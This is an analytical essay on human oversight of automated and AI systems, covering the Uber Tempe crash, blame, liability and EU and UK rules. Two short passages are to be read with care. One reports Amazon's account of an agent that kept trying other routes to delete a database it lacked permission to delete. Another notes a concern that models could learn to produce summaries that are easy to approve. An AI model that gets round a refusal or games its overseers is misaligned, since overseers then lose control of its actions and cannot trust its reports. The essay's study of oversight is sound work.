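Reliance on AI may also weaken people's ability to spot errors, which accountability depends on. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* found that people who had come to depend on direct answers from an AI became worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later went wrong. If an employer makes such a person accountable only after the habit has formed, she may check the AI's work and still miss its errors.

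She can still refuse to sign until someone gives her evidence she can evaluate, but she needs time to ask for it and a manager who will accept a delay.

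## Blame and legal liability when a human monitor fails

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the car, had a few seconds to react, whereas a lawyer can take as long as she likes to check a brief before signing it. Five years later, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber, which had built the driving system and designed her job, faced no criminal charge.

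### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Vasquez was alone in a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, on the second lap of a test route through Tempe. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to note anything unusual on a tablet. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch and one to take notes. Uber cut this to one person after fitting a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars.

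Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her more than five seconds before the car hit her.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object, which the system classifies as a vehicle. The car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other". The system predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane |
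| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle", with the same two predictions |
| 1.5 | The system registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The system registers a bicycle directly in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been. It then predicted her path as if she were a new object, and did not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

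Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the system waited for the operator to take over but did not alert her. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system would only slow the car gradually. In signal detection terms, Uber had set a strict response criterion for the brakes and was relying on Vasquez to catch the hazards the system missed.

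A camera inside the car showed that she looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One lap earlier, she had looked there for 26.5 seconds without a break on the section of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. This estimate seems cautious, because the car could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet with full braking. It covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, so an attentive driver could have started braking about 1.1 seconds before reaching her and still stopped in time.

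It is less clear what Vasquez was looking at. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided between these explanations.

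### How the operator and the company fared

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and it called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency.

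Complacency is only part of the explanation. It can account for why a driver's eyes drift from the road after 73 uneventful laps of the same route, but putting on a television show is a choice, and Uber prohibited operators from using phones.

Still, Uber had good reason to expect that operators would break this rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, even though they seldom looked at the camera footage and usually did so only after someone had reported a violation. They dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

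Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulations assumed perfect sensors. But after the crash Uber solved the radar problem and left Volvo's braking on. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the driver and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

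NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign blame, and US law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The decision on whether to charge Uber went to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. In a short letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but she gave no reasons. She also doubted that the video of the collision gave an accurate picture, and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driving seat should have seen. Herzberg appears on the video only about two seconds before the impact, but when police recreated the scene at the same time of night, an officer driving slowly towards the spot could see a stand-in for her from 637 feet away.

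Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. A prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee.

Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on terms it did not disclose. As Fortune (2018) pointed out, the settlement removed the chance that a court would use the case to set a precedent on liability for autonomous cars. Vasquez was convicted of a crime, while Uber paid a settlement and lost its permission to test in Arizona.

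### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails. But this protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

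One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators judged it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed "human error". It came out later that managers had ignored problems with a filter whose clogging started the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

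Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that focusing on their mistakes draws attention away from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Vasquez is a less clear case. The operators at Three Mile Island were looking at instruments that gave misleading readings, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and wasn't looking at it. In the last few seconds she had more control over the outcome than anyone else. But she had no say in whether the car would brake by itself, whether a colleague would sit next to her, or whether anyone would check the footage and warn her. Other people at Uber controlled those things, and they were not prosecuted. The moral crumple zone describes the prosecution fairly well, but not the NTSB investigation, which directed many of its findings at the company.

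### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

Experiments partly support Elish. IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* describes a Delft University of Technology study in which people put most of the blame on the driver of a partly automated car even when she could not reasonably have prevented the crash.

Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars where a human and a machine share control. When only one of the two had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Rahwan says in the institute's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to let car manufacturers off, and that regulators may have to correct for this.

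The result for single mistakes goes against Elish, because people do not automatically blame whoever is sitting in the car. It also seems to conflict with the Delft study. One possible explanation is that people count a failure to take over as a mistake, even when nobody could have taken over in time. If so, a human monitor will nearly always seem to have made a mistake, because her job is to prevent the machine's mistakes.

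A doctor who misses a diagnosis can look more culpable if an AI caught it. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had mock jurors consider a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist whose AI had also missed it fared about as well as one who had used no AI. Jurors were more lenient when they were told how often such a system is wrong.

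The payments reviewer could end up in the radiologist's position. If she approves an invoice that the screening software flagged, the log will record the warning but may not record that most such warnings are false. She could protect herself by refusing every flagged invoice, but then her review would add nothing to the software's screening.

Reading a few paragraphs about an imaginary crash is different from sitting through a trial, so these studies are better evidence of people's first reactions than of verdicts.

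### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued in 2022 that such rules can do harm. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance. An agency can then adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and point to the human as the safeguard, while the agency's leaders and the vendor escape scrutiny.

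Poland's job centres show how this can happen. Counsellors had the final say but almost never used it, and outside institutions had to deal with the system itself. Green wants that kind of scrutiny to happen before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could review and reject the agency's case.

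Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a badly written rule may still be better than none. If governments dropped the requirement, agencies could run the same algorithms with nobody able to stop them. An overseer with time and authority can also catch problems that no advance test covered, as the maintainer did when he refused the malicious code in July 2026. And lawmakers could rewrite the rules to require evidence that overseers catch errors.

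Green could accept most of this, since his own proposal also requires evidence. But if an agency has no such evidence, Green would not let it go ahead, whereas a defender might, on the grounds that some oversight is better than none. Green has the better case for a system that makes thousands of decisions with rare errors, because the human adds little protection and the agency may wrongly treat her presence as a reason to skip other safeguards. The defender's reply is more convincing for occasional decisions that someone has time to examine.

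### The European and British rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly answers Green because it addresses what an overseer can do, not merely whether she is present. As Bauer (2026) summarises it in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign overseers who are competent, trained and have enough authority. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot overturn its output.

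Such a standard is hard to enforce because an inspector can check whether a firm appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether she would notice an error. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using AI. Telling people to watch for that bias is unlikely to be enough.

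These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and education. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably in neither group.

Article 14 also does not settle who pays when an overseer fails. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a revised directive on defective products, which lets courts presume a defect when the technology is too complex for an injured person to prove one. This could help the victim of a crash but not the payments office, because only individuals can claim compensation under the directive.

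Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes nearly the opposite approach by trying to remove the need for a monitor. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without an occupant watching the road in case they need to step in. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over if the car issues a formal request called a transition demand.

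Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity". Regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it hides information about safety. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

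This protection would not have covered Vasquez. Her job was to watch the road and intervene, so the car was not driving itself under the British definition. But for the same reason, Uber could not have sold the car as self-driving.

The weak point of the British design is the transition demand. A user-in-charge who has been legitimately reading a book has to work out from scratch what is happening on the road, which people did slowly in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. She loses her immunity if she does not respond in time, so much depends on how much warning she gets.

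The British approach is also hard to copy. Regulators can compare a car with a careful and competent human driver, and can refuse to authorise it if it falls short. No comparable authority exists for AI agents that pay invoices, so a payments firm would itself have to set the standard and judge whether the agent meets it.

### Putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If somebody else has to pay, that party has little reason to prevent the accident.

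The reviewer is usually the most expensive safeguard in the payments office, and having her check every payment costs more than it saves. The firm can do much better by having her check only the riskiest payments, such as those to new bank details. She can't make that change herself, because the firm decides what she checks and how much time she has.

The developer may have an even cheaper remedy because it can spread the cost over many customers. Suppose 200 firms use the agent and each loses $5,000 a month through its errors. A $100,000 software change that halved those errors would save the firms $500,000 a month. If the payments office were the only customer, the same change would save $2,500 a month and take more than three years to pay for itself.

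The answer also depends on the error. The developer is best placed to fix an agent that misreads invoices, and the firm to fix a supplier list with the wrong code, like the one that sent NSF's money to the wrong Aerospace. The reviewer is the cheapest avoider when she has noticed a problem and only has to press a button. It makes sense to hold her responsible for approving a payment she knew was wrong, or for skipping a check she had time to do.

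Making her pay for every error she misses would achieve much less. If she caught 14% of errors, she would owe about $4,300 a month, more than two fifths of what her time costs the firm. She might resign or stop every payment that looked slightly unusual. (Whether liability makes people check more carefully in the first place is also uncertain, as the lawyers with invented citations showed.)

In the Tempe crash, the cheapest avoider depends on whether we consider the final seconds or the whole fleet. In the final seconds, it was clearly Vasquez, because she only had to look at the road. But Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone and had to keep all of them attentive for months, and instructions had already failed with at least 18 operators. For the fleet as a whole, the cheaper precautions were probably the ones Uber adopted after the crash, such as leaving Volvo's emergency braking on and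 using a camera to check where the driver was looking.

When both parties should take precautions, putting the whole loss on one removes the other's reason to be careful. Contracts can also override how the law assigns losses. If the developer's terms limit its liability to a refund of the fee, the payments office bears the loss even when the developer could have prevented it more cheaply.

### A jury divides the fault

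Many US courts let juries divide responsibility by assigning each party a percentage of the fault. A federal jury in Miami did this in the *Benavides* case in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

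The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation, its share of a $129 million total, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee, like Vasquez, was supposed to be watching a car that was driving itself but was looking down. But this time a jury also judged the company. It still put most of the fault on the driver, which fits the experiments on blame, but it also awarded punitive damages, which does not fit Rahwan's expectation that courts would tend to absolve manufacturers.

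The cheapest-avoider principle can make sense of the split. McGee could have left the phone on the floor. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, which would have protected people from every distracted owner, not only McGee. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was therefore in control of the car.

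If Tesla paid only compensation, it would bear a third of the harm and so have too little reason to prevent it, like the reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss from a missed error. The punitive damages raise its total payment to almost twice the harm. That may be excessive for one crash, but it could be about right if most similar crashes never lead to a payment.

Tesla has appealed the verdict. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw it out, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla's share of the compensation is $43 million, so the limit would be about $129 million and the total would fall from $243 million to roughly $172 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's statutory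 cap. A Florida senate bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

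## The argument that people should judge and answer for processes instead of watching them

A company that plans to use an AI agent can decide in advance who should prevent accidents, whereas a jury decides this after one has happened. Some people who work on security and AI governance think the company should name a person who decides whether the agent may run and answers for what it does, instead of relying on someone to watch the agent or approve its steps.

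### The steps of the argument

The argument begins with evidence that people who watch a mostly reliable process miss many of its rare errors, and that rewards, threats and training only partly help. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, argues that the law cannot require a person to step in at the moment an automated system fails, because that is when she is most disengaged and least able to react.

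A person must still answer for the result. An unpaid supplier needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right, and an AI agent has no money, licence or liberty to lose. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research* describes a "responsibility gap", in which an AI system's error harms someone and no human is clearly responsible. But a firm can hold a person accountable for errors without relying on that person to catch them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list correcting errors and being accountable as separate roles that a person in an automated system can have.

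According to this argument, a person can answer well for a process she does not watch. She sets limits on what the agent may do, judges evidence about how well it works, and decides whether it goes ahead. This should suit people better than watching, because she makes a single decision and can take her time over it. She can also see errors more easily, because a report on a month of test payments, for example, can list every known mistake on one page.

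That conclusion does not follow from the first two steps. People might be as bad at judging a process as they are at watching it, or the evidence they need to judge it might not exist.

### Accountability end to end at Amazon

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, is one of the argument's best-known proponents. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, Lyons (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans are not terribly consistent". He said that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one.

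His alternative is "accountability end to end". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so an activity log records that an agent acted on Eric's behalf, not that Eric did it. If one of the agent's scripts takes a service down, whoever deployed the agent has to answer for it, even if nobody approved the script. Amazon wants this to make people think harder about how they deploy agents.

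Amazon also restricts what agents can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and a further policy narrows these to the current task. Brandwine gave an example of why one restriction is seldom enough. An agent asked to upgrade a database can keep trying to delete and recreate it. If told only that it lacks permission, the agent tries another way to do this. Amazon got much better results by explaining to the agent that the deletion would disrupt a live service.

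Brandwine gave no figures on whether any of this reduces outages, and Amazon sells AI agents to customers who would rather not approve every step. But TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports similar views among security specialists, as companies prepare to deploy thousands of agents.

The Next Web reports that IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that putting humans in the loop instead amounts to "liability laundering". The phrase suggests a firm that adds a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses a similar term, "agency laundering", for inserting a technology into a decision and so obscuring who is morally responsible for it.

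IBM's charge could apply to Amazon's arrangement too. Suppose an engineer deploys an agent because her manager told her to, with permissions that another team chose, and the agent takes down a website. The log connects the agent to her, but if the company investigates no further, she is as much a moral crumple zone as someone watching a screen would be. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, would shift liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, partly because a person in the loop cannot make up for poor design.

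It is also unclear how consistently Amazon has followed Brandwine's approach. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on internal emails and briefs about a "trend of incidents", some linked to AI-assisted software changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, based on that report, states that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off every AI-assisted change.

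*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied requiring such sign-off, and said that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved code written by AI. Both accounts could be true if managers proposed the rule and then dropped or narrowed it, but Amazon did not say that. If the rule did exist, it was close to the repeated approval that Brandwine criticised three months later. Senior engineers can also get tired when they have to sign off dozens of changes a day.

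### The Qualified Person who certifies medicines

The pharmaceutical industry has used release decisions for decades. Under EU law, a medicine manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, a professional with a relevant degree and usually two years' experience in the industry. No batch may go on sale until she has certified that the firm made and tested it in line with the law and the product's licence. The EU's manufacturing rules let her rely on other people's work and the firm's quality system instead of watching production herself, provided she keeps checking that this reliance is justified.

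She needs that system because tests on the finished product can't prove much by themselves. A standard sterility test on a large batch of injections uses 20 units. If one unit in 100 were contaminated, even a perfect test would miss the contamination 82% of the time. Manufacturers therefore depend mainly on evidence that the sterilisation worked, such as records of time and temperature. Regulators let some products go on sale with that evidence instead of a sterility test.

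Nobody knows how much Qualified Persons improve safety, because every EU manufacturer must have one and researchers have no comparison group. Personal accountability did not help them catch an impurity in valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, that nobody was testing for. In 2018 regulators learned that some valsartan contained NDMA, which probably causes cancer. The contamination apparently began after a Chinese manufacturer changed its process in 2012. The required tests did not look for NDMA, so Qualified Persons certified contaminated batches for years. Contaminated valsartan also reached patients in the United States, where a company's quality unit approves batches and the law does not require a Qualified Person.

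### Executives who certify company accounts

After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no important falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They must also state that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent and catch errors in its accounts, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses. At larger companies, outside auditors test those controls too. A chief executive can therefore sign without having seen any individual invoice, because she has evidence about the system that processes invoices.

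An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if she does so wilfully. An honest mistake is not a crime, so prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew, which can be difficult. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over its accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. By contrast, the US government's certifying officers can owe money even when they are not at fault.

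Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. An executive can truthfully certify accounts that record such a decision. The scandals and the Act's stricter rules for auditors may also explain the change, so the study cannot isolate the effect of certification.

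Executives also often fail to report weak controls in time. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of such weaknesses. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses at the time.

### What a signature rests on

Both roles give the signer records to consult, tests by people who did not do the work, authority to refuse, and something to lose personally. A finance director deciding whether to release a payments agent would need the same support, but much of it would depend on her employer.

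| Support | Qualified Person | Executive | Finance director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Production and laboratory records for each batch | Accounts and documented controls | Invoices, orders and bank records that the agent cannot alter |
| Independent tests | Laboratory tests and official inspections | Outside auditors | Random checks by someone who does not run the agent |
| Authority to refuse | The batch cannot go on sale without her | The company cannot file a proper report without her | Whatever the company gives her |
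| Personal exposure | Suspension or penalties under national law | Prison, fines and loss of bonuses | Whatever her contract and the company's rules provide |

None of this makes the signer fully independent. A Qualified Person usually works for the company that wants to sell the batch, and an executive's bonus may depend on the profits she certifies.

### Deciding whether to release the payments agent

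Suppose the finance director will release the agent only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its payments are wrong. During a trial period the agent prepares payments but does not send them. A checker compares a random sample with the original invoices, orders and bank details. If the error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n checks turning up no errors would be

0.999ⁿ

If an agent's error rate is 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. Zero errors in 3,000 random checks therefore supports an error rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This means that an agent with an error rate at or above that limit would pass the test no more than about one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is good enough.

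The calculation assumes that the checker spots every error in the sample. If she finds only 80%, she needs about 3,750 clean checks (3,000 divided by 0.8). At $1 a check, the trial would cost $3,750, compared with $10,000 a month to check every payment. If she finds only 14%, like the testers who approved commands, she needs more than 21,000 clean checks, or over two months of payments. The office can estimate her detection rate by planting errors in the sample, which is safe because the agent is not yet sending any money.

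The agent in this example makes one error in 1,000, exactly the limit, so it has only a 5% chance of passing. Even an agent that made a tenth as many errors would fail about a quarter of the time. The finance director therefore has to consider how many errors the company can accept before she chooses a limit. On the earlier figures, checking every payment is worth the cost only if more than 1 in 400 are wrong, so 1 in 400 would be a reasonable limit. If the checker finds 80% of errors, about 1,500 checks that find no errors would support that limit. The agent would still fail 70% of the time, because a single detected error is enough to fail it.

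A larger sample lets her tolerate a few errors. If she has 5,300 payments checked and accepts up to five detected errors, she keeps the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 400, and the agent passes about 75% of the time. The checks cost $5,300, which is still about half the price of checking everything for one month.

The result applies only while the agent and its work stay much the same. The release should lapse when the developer updates the underlying model or the company changes its supplier list. The office should also keep sampling payments. If it checks 500 a month and the error rate rises to 1 in 100, a checker who finds 80% of errors has a 98% chance of finding at least one that month.

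### Why a clean sample does not rule out a catastrophe

Suppose one payment in 100,000 sends $1 million to a criminal. The chance that 3,000 random checks include such a payment is 3%. But the agent makes 120,000 payments a year, so the chance of at least one in the first year is 70%. These losses average $10 per payment, compared with 50 cents for the ordinary $500 errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the office would need to check 300,000 payments, or two and a half years' worth, and find none that went to a criminal.

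The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent and accidental. One wrong supplier code can misdirect every later payment to that supplier. A fraudster who finds a type of fake invoice that the agent accepts will send more of them, and a sample taken before the fraud began cannot include any.

Limits on what the agent can do protect the company better against losses like these. The bank could refuse any payment above $5,000 unless a person signs for it, hold payments to new bank details for a day, and stop the agent once it reaches a daily total. These limits cap the damage even if nobody knows how likely the failure is. They should be built into the bank's system and not just written in the agent's instructions, because an agent may look for a way around a refusal, as Brandwine found.

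### Analysts who adopted an agent's preferences

A release decision is a useful safeguard only if the person who signs it has actually made it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tested how far experts make their own decisions when they work with an agent. It describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions.

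In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts used Anthropic's coding agent to estimate the benefit of an advice programme for farmers and recommend whether to expand or end it. The task involved four choices about method, each with two defensible options. For example, analysts could measure a farm's productivity by its crop per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs. A coin flip secretly decided which option each analyst's agent would favour, and the agent had to argue for that option honestly.

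The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time, so the coin flip decided the outcome in roughly 72% of cases. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and about 7% of the time when it agreed.

When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

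Professionals gave wrong explanations for their own decisions before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but most of the estate agents denied it and credited their professional judgement. A manager who asks someone to explain a decision may therefore hear a fluent, sincere explanation that leaves out the main cause.

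The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. The coin flip for that decision shifted analysts' choices by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence. If it is right, an agent can largely determine a conclusion by influencing the steps that lead to it.

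The trial has other limits, and *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes several of them. The researchers instructed the agent to take a side and used only one task, with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

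Following the agent was not an error in this trial, because both options were reasonable. Someone with no strong opinion may sensibly accept a suggestion. But agents favour some options even when nobody tells them to. In a separate test without such instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If twenty companies use the same model, their analysts may agree with one another only because they share it.

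The agent also prevented many mistakes. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A company that banned the agent to keep its analysts independent would probably get slower and much worse analyses. It makes more sense to let the agent do the calculations and protect the analysts' independence on choices that have no single right answer.

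The finance director has to make several such choices, including whether a payment that goes out a day late counts as wrong and whether a wrong payment of $50,000 should count for more than one of $50. If the agent drafts the test plan, she may adopt its answers and later defend them as her own. An auditor who looks only for mistakes would not notice, because neither answer is a mistake. She can reduce the risk by writing down her definitions and her limit before she consults the agent. Turner (2026) suggests another test in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Before putting his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives.

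### Losing the skill to judge

The person who judges a process also has to understand the work, and people may stop learning it or forget it once an AI does it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

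The drop is worrying, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The doctors also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so they may have been more hurried. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. Either way, patients examined without the AI would be worse off.

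There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers, most of them junior, used a software library that was new to them. Those who had AI help averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did much better than those who handed the work over to the AI.

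In the payments office, the clerks who now handle invoices know what a normal one looks like. If the agent takes over all their work, in five years the office may have nobody who can check a sample properly, and the finance director's 3,750 clean checks would mean much less. Processing some invoices by hand would give new staff a way to learn.

### Two critiques from 2026

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on an agent practise the task less, so they become worse at judging its work and approve more of it without much thought. If developers then treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, that model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make the next overseer's job even harder.

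Mitchell and colleagues describe the last part as a potential loop, and they have not measured it. Much of their evidence for the earlier parts comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, or who reported finding it hard to stay engaged. A more convincing study would measure how well overseers detect errors before and after a year in the job. Their claim is plausible, especially given the colonoscopy results, but still largely an extrapolation from using AI to overseeing it.

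They also challenge the case for release decisions. They argue that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that checking its output misses some errors, so someone has to assess its actions while it runs. A test before release can't cover everything, but that doesn't mean a person can do the assessing, and their own review gives many reasons to doubt it. Software can monitor the agent continuously and stop it at a fixed limit. A person can investigate once it has stopped, when a delay is less likely to cause harm.

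In practice the two sides recommend many of the same things. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's, review completed batches of work, look for planted errors and regularly do the task without AI. They also want approvals to come from people who don't benefit from them. They point out that several of these measures work even when the overseer's attention is failing.

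In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork with scientists testing AI agents in a biology laboratory. They argue that an overseer needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and intervene in time. Companies tend to provide only the last of these, for example as a pause button, which doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

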